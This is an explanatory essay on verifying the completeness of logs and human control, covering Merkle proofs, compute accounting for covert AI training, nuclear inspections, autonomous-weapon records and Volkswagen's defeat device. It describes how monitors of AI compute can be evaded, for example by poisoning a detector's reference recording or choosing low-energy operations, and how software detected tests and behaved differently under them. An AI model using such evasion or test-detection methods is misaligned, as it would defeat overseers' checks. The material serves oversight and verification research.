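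A consistency proof shows that the lender has only added entries. Suppose the regulator received k as the root on Monday, when the log held four loans, and a new root on Tuesday, when it held seven. The lender only needs to send l. If k and l combine to give Tuesday's root, Monday's four loans are still in the log, unchanged and in the same order. If Monday's log had held three loans, the proof would consist of c, d, g and l. The regulator would rebuild the old root from g and c, and the new one from all four hashes.

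These proofs are reliable only if every verifier has the same root. A lender could keep two trees and give one root to the regulator and another to its rival. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can defeat the checks by showing different clients inconsistent versions of the log, so their design has to treat each log as a trusted third party. The regulator and the rival can prevent this by comparing the roots they receive each day, or the lender can publish its root in a newspaper.

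None of this reveals that the car loans are missing. The lender never put them in the tree, so every root is correct and every proof succeeds. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, because the lender can assign the numbers after choosing what to log. To find off-log decisions, a verifier needs some evidence not selected by the lender.

### Making unlogged decisions worthless

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a company called a certification authority. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued a false certificate for Google, which somebody then used to spy on people in Iran. Cases like this led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities submit new certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to including the certificate. Google's Chrome has rejected newly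 issued public certificates without such timestamps since 2018, and Apple introduced a similar rule that year, so an authority that skips the logs sells certificates that most visitors' browsers reject.

In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission. Symantec's own investigation first counted 23 improper test certificates, but Google found more in the logs, and the total eventually exceeded 2,600.

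This approach requires a gatekeeper that every decision must pass before it takes effect and that refuses unlogged decisions. It fails wherever people can bypass the gatekeeper. For instance, much software other than browsers accepts certificates without checking for a timestamp.

An independent registration service would record the lender's loan offers but miss its refusals, as the comparison with stock exchanges showed. A law could close much of this gap by treating an application as approved unless the lender logged a refusal within 30 days. The lender might respond by discouraging people before they formally apply, perhaps with an "eligibility checker" on its website that records nothing.

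Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world and hashing all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind randomly chosen hashes, to be checked in a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96. A hidden job could still run, but the operator would struggle to get its results out unnoticed.

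Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built a demonstration device when they published the design. It relies on physical monitoring to stop anyone from installing a secret transmitter, and it does not cover data centres that the operator never declared.

### Comparing the log with someone else's record

A lending regulator could compare a lender's log with a credit agency's bills, just as financial regulators can match two banks' reports of the same trade. Lenders usually buy a report on each applicant before deciding. If the agency billed for 10,600 applicants and the log contains 9,000 decisions, the lender has to explain the other 1,600. Some of those people may have withdrawn their applications, and the regulator can contact a few to check.

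For computing power, the equivalent records belong to cloud providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors use providers' allocation logs, billing records and usage data to calculate how much computing each customer has received:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose an AI developer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the developer uses 40 percent of that speed, for a total of about 10²⁴ operations. If the developer's log of experiments accounts for only half of that total, the log is probably incomplete.

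The comparison is useful only if the other company keeps its own records and has no reason to help with the cheating. A customer can split its work among several providers, so the proposal would probably need a way for providers to share information. A developer that owns its data centres has no provider to compare with. Even a perfect match shows only how many decisions or jobs there were. The credit agency, for example, knows that the lender requested a report, but not whether anyone there read it.

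### Adding up the computing

Even work inside a company's own data centre occupies chips, which cannot do other work at the same time. If a verifier knows the total capacity and the logged work fills nearly all of it, there is little room for hidden work. The review-time bound applies similar reasoning to staff hours, but it exposes a false claim by showing that staff had too few hours for the review claimed, whereas here the suspicious sign is capacity that the log does not explain.

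*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to catch large, secret AI training runs. At random times, on average once every ten days, the software built into each chip would save a hash of the part of the model then in the chip's memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the owner for training records that explain the hashes. They would also track chip sales, so that an owner could not keep some chips off the list inspectors pick from.

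Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a secret run of about 10²⁵ operations. A randomly inspected chip has about a 0.3 percent chance of holding evidence of the run. The number of inspections n needed for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one such chip satisfies

(1 − 0.003)ⁿ = 0.1

so n is about 770 a year. A run the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would use only ten chips, and catching it would take about 24,300 inspections. Shavit also acknowledges that many older chips lack the necessary security features. Some chips would need exemptions too, because inspectors cannot reliably tell AI training from other scientific work, and the guarantee would not cover those chips.

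For known data centres, Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the logged work with the chips' activity:

| What the verifier measures | How it accounts for logged work | How a company could hide other work |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that chips are active | Calculates the hours that the work should have taken | Run the logged work more efficiently than the verifier assumes |
| Operations, estimated from power use | Compares them with the operations that the logged work requires | Choose operations that use little energy |
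| Patterns in power use or data traffic | Matches them to the patterns of logged jobs | Reproduce the expected pattern in fewer hours |

A wrong assumption about chip efficiency can hide a lot of computing. Over a month, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose the log lists 10²⁴ operations and the verifier assumes that the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed. The logged work would then account for 694,000 chip-hours, or 96 percent of the total. If the chips actually ran at 50 percent, the work took only 556,000 chip-hours, and the company could have used the other 139,000, about 19 percent of the total, for something secret. If the verifier instead assumed 50 percent, an honest company running at 40 percent would be unable to explain almost a quarter of its chip-hours.

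Measuring power does not settle the matter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfectly accurate power meter could miss, using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips. Let h be the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Their figures imply a limit on hidden work, as a share of that same capacity, of

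hidden share ≤ min[2.14h + 0.26, 2(1 − h)]

The first expression comes from energy. The company can run its declared work on numbers that take little energy to process, such as zeros, and use the energy it saves for hidden work, because the verifier has to allow for numbers that take more. The second expression comes from time, and it has a factor of two because the hidden work can use a less precise number format that runs twice as fast. The limit peaks at 1.16, when h = 0.42. At that point, the meter could miss more operations than the chip could perform in the declared format over the whole period.

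That worst case may be unattainable, because one program might not reach all of its extremes at once. Even so, Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. Under their strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. Power readings are therefore fairly weak evidence unless the verifier also knows a lot about the work.

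Patterns in a chip's supply current look more promising. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to a single chip and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (answering requests and idling). The detector caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

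The weak point is the reference recording. When Kimpson recorded only one kind of permitted work, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of idle time, a fault that no verifier could overlook. A corrupted reference was more dangerous. After he added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one hidden training run and gave no sign of a fault. A company could exploit this by secretly training a model on the day the inspectors make their recording.

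A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which such a meter detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. An operator that drastically varied the work in each training step could escape detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result, so the meter may help a rival slow a cheat down even if the run goes undetected.

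These methods of adding up capacity also require the declared work to be real, since a company could otherwise fill the log with invented jobs until all the chips were accounted for. Verifiers can test for this by repeating some of the work, although AI models often give slightly different answers when they process the same request twice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces this variation by fixing the random numbers used to choose each token (a word or piece of a word). More than 98 percent of the tokens then match when the verifier recalculates them. With 300 tokens, the test can almost perfectly detect a provider that has substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that produces bit-for-bit identical results, so a verifier could demand an exact match.

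Both methods test only the outputs that the company hands over. They can expose invented jobs, but a company that omitted half its real jobs would pass.

None of this would reveal the car loans, because a laptop can run a credit model 1,600 times in seconds. Measuring computing power is a much better check on AI developers, whose largest experiments occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Even then, it can show that an experiment is missing from the log, but not whether a person or a machine chose to run it.

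### Sampling from outside

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The regulator can treat the log as the first catch. Suppose it surveys the public, finds 200 people whose loan applications the lender decided that day, and looks for them in the log of 9,000. If 170 appear, the log contains about 85 percent of all decisions:

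total ≈ 9,000 × 200 / 170 ≈ 10,600

About 1,600 decisions are therefore missing. With a sample of this size, the 95 percent range for the total number of decisions is roughly 10,000 to 11,300. Even if all 200 people had appeared in the log, the regulator could not rule out that about 1.5 percent of decisions were missing.

The regulator should collect the log's Merkle root before it tells the lender whom it has found. Otherwise the lender could add the missing 30 people and claim that they were there all along. Collecting the root first prevents this, although a Merkle tree cannot show that a log is complete.

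The estimate assumes that logged and unlogged decisions are equally likely to turn up in the sample. If the survey mostly reaches people who applied online, while the missing loans came through car dealers, nearly everyone in the sample will be in the log and the estimate will be too low. Census offices face the same problem. The US Census Bureau used a follow-up survey to estimate that the 2020 census undercounted Hispanic residents by about 5 percent, but people who avoid a census may also avoid the survey. The regulator could reduce the problem by sampling car dealers' customers separately, but it would first have to suspect that loans were missing from that channel. For decisions inside a company, there may be no customers to ask.

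### Messages that US banks did not keep

American financial firms must keep their staff's business messages so that regulators can inspect them. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million to the SEC and the CFTC because it had not kept business messages that employees sent by WhatsApp, text and personal email. Managers who were supposed to enforce the rules had used these channels too. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms over such failures and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, and the CFTC had imposed more than $1 billion.

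Checking the archived messages for alterations would not have exposed the missing ones, which never reached the archive. The JPMorgan case reportedly began when investigators working on another matter obtained from another party messages that the bank had not handed over. The SEC then widened its inquiry, and regulators found more missing messages when firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of bankers and traders.

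Some firms, including the investment bank Qatalyst Partners, reported their own violations. Qatalyst also cooperated and fixed the problem, and the SEC settled with it in September 2024 without a fine. But the practice had been common at JPMorgan since at least 2018, so even a widespread violation known to many employees went unpunished for about three years.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it where Iraq said it was. At Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, they inspected the declared buildings while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme elsewhere on the site.

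After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in several ways. One used calutrons, machines with huge magnets that the United States had developed in the 1940s. Inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. For years, the agency had been checking that Iraq's declarations were correct without being able to tell that they were incomplete.

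In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing inspection arrangements. It requires them to declare much more, including uranium mines, the making of centrifuge parts, some research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. States also report exports of specialised equipment, and the agency can compare these reports with information from the importing country.

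Nuclear inspectors may visit places other than those holding declared material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust, which may reveal microscopic particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol makes undeclared nuclear work harder to hide, but it cannot prove that there is none. It is also voluntary. About 140 states have it in force, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. A lending regulator could similarly require a lender to list every channel through which it makes loans, then visit its offices at short notice to look for others. If the regulator could inspect only the room where the lender keeps its log, it would repeat the agency's earlier mistake of concentrating on declared sites.

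### AI tools that employers have not approved

A company may not know how automated its own work is. A reviewer at a lender might copy each loan application into a chatbot on her phone, wait three minutes and sign off on whatever answer it gives. The lender's log would show the case, a genuine signature and a plausible review time, but not the chatbot, so the lender would sincerely report that a person made the decision.

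Many employees seem to use AI without telling their employers. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, almost half said they had used it in ways that broke company policy, and 57 percent said they had hidden their use or presented AI-generated work as their own.

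This is one of the largest surveys on the subject, and it covers many kinds of jobs. But it ended in January 2025, so current figures may be quite different. The answers are self-reported, and people who hide AI use from their managers may hide it from a survey too. The percentages also don't measure how often AI influenced an important decision. An employee who secretly asks a chatbot to polish an email is counted the same as one who secretly lets it decide whether to refuse a loan.

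Monitoring office computers would catch some of this use, but would miss chatbots on private phones. A ban could push employees towards their phones. The lender would probably get a more complete log by providing an approved AI tool that records reviewers' questions and its answers.

A regulator could also survey employees about unapproved AI use without exposing individuals. In a randomised-response survey, each person secretly flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if tails. No single yes proves that the person used unapproved AI, but if 60 percent say yes, the true rate is about 20 percent, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. With 1,000 employees, the margin of error is about six percentage points. With the 20 reviewers at a small lender, it is more than 40 points, so the method can measure unapproved use across an industry but not at one such lender.

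## Records of human control over weapons between rival states

The two lenders have a regulator that can demand their logs, but rival states do not. A record detailed enough to prove that a soldier controlled an attack could also show an enemy how the soldier's weapons and sensors work. Yet states have strong reasons to want this proof from each other, because a weapon that chooses its own targets can react in a fraction of a second, while an opponent that waits for human approval may lose the target or the weapon. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

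Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A remotely operated drone may have the same body, camera and explosives, but a person chooses its targets. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons alone, because inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts. However, around 40 countries already own armed drones and are unlikely to give them up soon.

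### Sealing the record of an attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a treaty under which a person must decide on each use of force by a robotic weapon, except in defence against missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a human decision. To check compliance, it relies on a cryptographic method called commit-and-reveal, in which one party fixes a secret in a form nobody can read and later opens it in a way that lets others confirm it has not changed.

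Suppose an operator in country A uses a drone to attack a vehicle belonging to country B. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what her screen showed, a video of her hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify her and the commander responsible. The codes could be stored in physical keys without which the weapon does not work.
2. A "glass box" on the console, a monitoring device whose hardware and software are public, stores the time of the attack command and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the record. Together these form a "use of force identifier".
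3. A second glass box on the drone notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the drone's own data. The console also sends its identifier to this box immediately after the attack.
4. Inspectors from an international treaty organisation periodically collect the identifiers. Country A keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, country B alleges that the drone chose its own target. The organisation asks A for the record, recalculates the hash, and checks that the command came before the shot.

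Altmann would also let the organisation open records at random. If 5 percent of A's attacks were autonomous, a random sample of 50 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one, though inspectors would still have to recognise it. He suggests waiting months, but probably not much more than a year, before opening the records, so that they no longer help the enemy. But the war may be over by then, and exposing a state that won with autonomous weapons would not reverse its victory.

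Each identifier includes a time, so a stolen database of identifiers would show an enemy when A attacked and how often. Gubrud and Altmann argue that the enemy would get only gibberish, which seems too optimistic. The organisation would have to guard the database, at least during a war.

They also want A to be able to reveal selected details of an attack. A single hash of the whole record would not allow this, because inspectors need the complete record to recalculate it. With a Merkle tree, A could seal the video, the commands and the identities as separate entries, then open only the commands. Short entries could be guessed, however. If B knew the codes of all 40 operators in a unit, it could hash each one and see which matched. To prevent this, A should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal the number only when it opens that entry.

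### What a state could still fake or omit

Like the lenders' signed approvals, a sealed record may be misleading from the start. The simplest deception would be rubber-stamping, where software chooses the target and a soldier presses the button whenever a light comes on. Inspectors might notice that she approved every target within half a second, so A would have to train her to wait. The delay would make the weapon much slower, and speed is probably the main military reason for making it autonomous. The scheme could therefore limit the advantage of cheating even when it failed to detect it.

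Country A could also have a computer generate the video of the operator and issue the command in the operator's place. This was much harder in 2013 than it is now. Country A would have to make the fake video before the drone fired, and the video would have to match the drone's own data, which the second glass box seals separately. Inspectors could make faking the video harder by checking the console's camera and wiring, but Country A would control the console between their visits.

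Under the proposal, a commander must be able to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on machine assessment, and must hold fire if she can't. Software that marks likely targets on the screen would make it difficult to prove that she hadn't relied on it. The scheme also seals records of attacks but keeps none of the targets operators rejected, so inspectors could not calculate how often operators refuse.

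Country A could also leave attacks out of its records. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but A could keep some drones off the register or disconnect the box that detects firing. Country B has its own evidence of when and where it was hit, and could give the treaty organisation a list of attacks to compare with A's identifiers. The comparison would be imperfect, since B may mistake an artillery shell for a drone or invent an attack to embarrass A.

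Records can also disappear in a war. Suppose an honest army loses 2 percent of its records when the enemy destroys its equipment. In a sample of 100 attacks, inspectors would find about two records missing. If another army had the same losses but also falsely claimed to have lost the records of the 5 percent of attacks that its weapons carried out alone, inspectors would find about seven missing. One missing record proves nothing, but an army that repeatedly loses more records than its opponents should have to explain why.

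Drones that destroy themselves when they attack pose the hardest problem because they leave no glass box for inspectors to collect. Altmann proposes that each drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate both hashes. Both halves of the evidence would then come from the station. Jamming can also cut the radio link, which is a common reason for letting a drone finish an attack by itself. Data would therefore go missing most often where militaries were most tempted to use autonomy. Altmann acknowledges that these drones need their own rules and that researchers have yet to study cheating systematically.

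### Software that a state can switch on after an inspection

The main objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that it would be hard to verify, because autonomy is software. Gubrud and Altmann concede that turning a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one might be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Armies would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their control programs. Even if inspectors read them and found nothing, Altmann notes, the army could quickly install a different version afterwards. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although it recommended seeking technical ways to verify future agreements.

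Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argues that inspectors should look for evidence of human control in each attack instead of trying to prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. This argument is convincing for weapons that a state uses regularly, since every attack creates a record that someone may later examine. It is much weaker for a state that saves the autonomous mode for the first day of a major war, because that state would have no suspicious attacks to explain until it was too late for the victim.

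Gubrud and Altmann also argue that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide from foreign intelligence services. This may be true of a large new weapon, but an army could test a modified drone during an ordinary exercise while an operator sat at the console and did nothing. It could do much of the remaining testing in simulation.

Battlefield evidence may help show whether people controlled an attack. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions faster than a person could manage and for attacks by more drones than the operators could control. This resembles the review-time bound. If 200 separate targets are chosen for 200 drones within two minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds for each, A would need at least 50 operators to choose them all. Drones on preset GPS routes can also attack in large numbers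 without choosing targets, so Kallenborn gives more weight to drones that adapt to unexpected events.

Investigators can also examine drones that have crashed or been shot down. Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, so there is plenty of wreckage. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably operated alone. Kallenborn considers the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone could not operate alone, though the presence of such a chip is inconclusive. Encryption and self-destruct mechanisms may prevent examination.

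Kallenborn does not expect such checks to stop autonomous weapons completely, but thinks they could deter the worst uses. Outside evidence and sealed records probably work better together. Altmann would treat suspiciously fast reactions and oversized swarms as grounds for opening the records of an attack. A state that refused to open them would have to explain both the refusal and the original evidence.

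Altmann argues that the technology is cheap and that armies already record their remote attacks, so the main obstacle is political. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly concludes that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices such as weapons faces severe political challenges. *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a brief overview by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), outlines possible challenges and solutions for policymakers but does not propose a full verification system.

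States might still accept a ban without verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that countries regularly respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding "dumdum" bullets, even though neither ban has compliance measures. But these bans are a weak precedent, because the weapons they cover offer a much smaller military advantage than faster decisions across a whole army.

### What governments have accepted

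Governments have made several commitments to human control, but none gives a rival a way to check it. The main American policy is the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target. The department reviews designs for compliance, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. These reviews are internal, so they give China or Russia no independent evidence.

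A government can also change its own policy. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026). Two months earlier the Pentagon had approved new targeting principles without publishing them. The principles describe systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and suggest that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's account. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, since the principles concern future systems and the official was describing current practice, but a rival could not tell when that practice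 changed.

The number of weapons to monitor will probably grow. The United States wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed weapons to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In November 2026 its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

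*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate does not set up verification. The experts could include verification in the instrument, but the countries that oppose binding rules would also have to agree to any inspections.

China and the United States have made a narrower commitment on nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use these weapons. They did not agree to inspections or an exchange of records. Commit-and-reveal would help little here, because it checks attacks that have already happened, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The two governments could seal records of exercises instead,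 but a state might keep people in charge during exercises and plan not to in a war.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each government would learn how the other says it keeps people in charge, but could not confirm from this exchange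 alone that it does so.

The United States and China were still developing the incident channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. Even then, each government would learn only about the incidents the other chose to report, which would be unlikely to include a drone selecting its own target and hitting the enemy.

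## Volkswagen's defeat device and behaviour that changes under test

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test, kept pollution low during the test, and let it rise on the road. Regulators call such a mechanism a defeat device. Researchers later reverse-engineered the software, so the case shows in unusual detail how a company can pass a check and defeat its purpose. A lender could use the same trick by staffing its review desk only for inspections. A state that keeps soldiers in charge only during exercises could likewise pass every inspection until a war began.

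### How the software recognised a test

American and European regulators have long tested cars on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed speed profile, such as the American FTP-75, which lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Regulators publish these profiles so that independent laboratories can repeat the test, but manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a test looks like.

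In 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, explained how Volkswagen exploited this. The computer that controls the engine contained a function with the misleading name "acoustic condition", which worked as follows:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If these are within set limits, it assumes that a test may have begun. One version accepted temperatures from −50°C to 140°C, so almost any journey qualified.
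2. It tracks how far the car has travelled and how much time has passed since the car first exceeded a set speed.
3. It compares these figures with pairs of curves, seven in one version and ten in a later one. Each pair marks the least and greatest distance that a car could have covered by that time in an official test.
4. Once the car has strayed outside every pair, the software rules out a test and switches to normal driving. A timer or a count of engine revolutions can also trigger the switch.
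5. In some later versions, turning the steering wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second helped to rule out a test, because nobody needs to steer on rollers.

The software treated every journey as a test until something ruled that out. Misclassifying an ordinary journey as a test only made the car run cleanly for longer than necessary, but if the software had misclassified a test as an ordinary journey, the higher emissions could have exposed Volkswagen.

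In normal driving, the software could change how much fuel it injected and how much exhaust gas it sent back into the engine. Recirculating exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, but produces more soot, which wears out the car's particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, and Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000.

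Contag and colleagues also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X. It cleaned the car's NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test, which was arguably true, since a timer only measures how long the engine has run. In the early 1990s General Motors used the air conditioning to distinguish tests from ordinary driving, because testers kept it switched off.

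To find out how widespread Volkswagen's device was, the researchers collected firmware, the software stored in the engine computer, from Volkswagen's own repair portal and from car-tuning enthusiasts. Their program, CurveDiff, searched for places where the code looked up two curves at the same moment and checked whether the distance travelled lay between them. It then compared the curves with published test profiles. Of the 924 firmware images it successfully analysed, 406 contained the device, and 333 of those had at least one active profile. The average analysis took less than two minutes.

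These figures count software versions, not cars, and the sample was not random. The program would also have missed Fiat's timer, because it looked only for curves.

### How road tests exposed the cars

Regulators already knew this method from heavy truck engines. In October 1998 seven manufacturers reached settlements with the US government worth about $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties. The government alleged that software in about 1.3 million engines kept NOx low in the laboratory and let it rise at steady motorway speeds. The settlements led to on-road testing, and engineers at West Virginia University developed portable equipment for it.

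The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, later hired the university to test diesel cars in the same way. The university's emissions centre proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by CAFEE (2019). Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three cars around California with measuring equipment on board and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). The report did not name the cars, which were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

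| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the legal limit | NOx on the test bench |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly routes | Not tested |

On a trip of nearly 4,000 km, the Passat emitted an average of 0.26 grams of NOx per kilometre, about 16 times its result on the test bench. However, it stayed below the limit on flat stretches of motorway with cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and warned that results from three cars might not apply to others.

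The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014, but CARB tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Contag and colleagues dated the firmware containing the steering check to December 2014 as well, so Volkswagen seems to have refined its device during the investigation.

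Scientific American reported that Volkswagen admitted using the defeat device only when regulators refused to certify its 2016 models until it explained the readings. On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Two months later, company officials told the EPA that its allegations about some larger diesel engines applied to all of Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesel models from 2009 to 2016. The EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015) lists these models.

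It took the threat of losing a year's sales to make Volkswagen explain the measurements. A lending regulator that found suspicious review times would need similar power to withhold a lender's licence until the lender explained them.

### Penalties and trials up to 2026

Volkswagen has paid more than $20 billion in fines and compensation in the United States, according to *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. This includes about $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties that the company accepted in January 2017. American courts sent two employees to prison that year, one for seven years and the other for 40 months.

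German criminal cases have taken much longer. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and put the damage at about €2.1 billion, according to inSüdthüringen's *VW-Abgasskandal*. The four have appealed. The court has provisionally halted the case against Martin Winterkorn, chief executive at the time of the scandal, because of his health. He denies any criminal responsibility.

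The last of five large fraud trials in Braunschweig, against six former managers and employees, opened on 24 November 2026, and hearings are planned until December 2028. Prosecutors believe the case involves more than nine million vehicles, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre* (2026).

Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence of 21 months and had to pay €1.1 million. The judgment is now final, according to wallstreet-online's *VW-Abgasaffäre ohne Ende*. He also agreed to pay Volkswagen €4.1 million towards damage of around €300 million, but in October 2026 a court in Celle declared the shareholders' approval of that deal invalid, according to *Dieselskandal* (2026) and ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). A manager deciding today whether to dismiss the review desk might reasonably expect to retire before any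 court heard his case.

The definition of a defeat device is also disputed. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on sample vehicles from five other manufacturers, in litigation involving about 1.6 million claims. The claimants argued that a car's emissions should barely differ inside and outside the test. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) reports that the court instead required proof of an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the car behave differently when it detected the test. The court found such devices in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën vehicles but none in the Ford, Renault or Nissan samples. Appeals are likely.

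Two lenders writing an agreement would face the same choice. If a breach requires proof of intent, a lender can blame its empty review desk on a staffing problem. If any large gap between inspected and ordinary weeks is a breach, some honest lenders will break the agreement because several reviewers caught flu. The second rule is probably better, since neither lender could search the other's emails for a motive, but the penalty for a first gap should then be mild.

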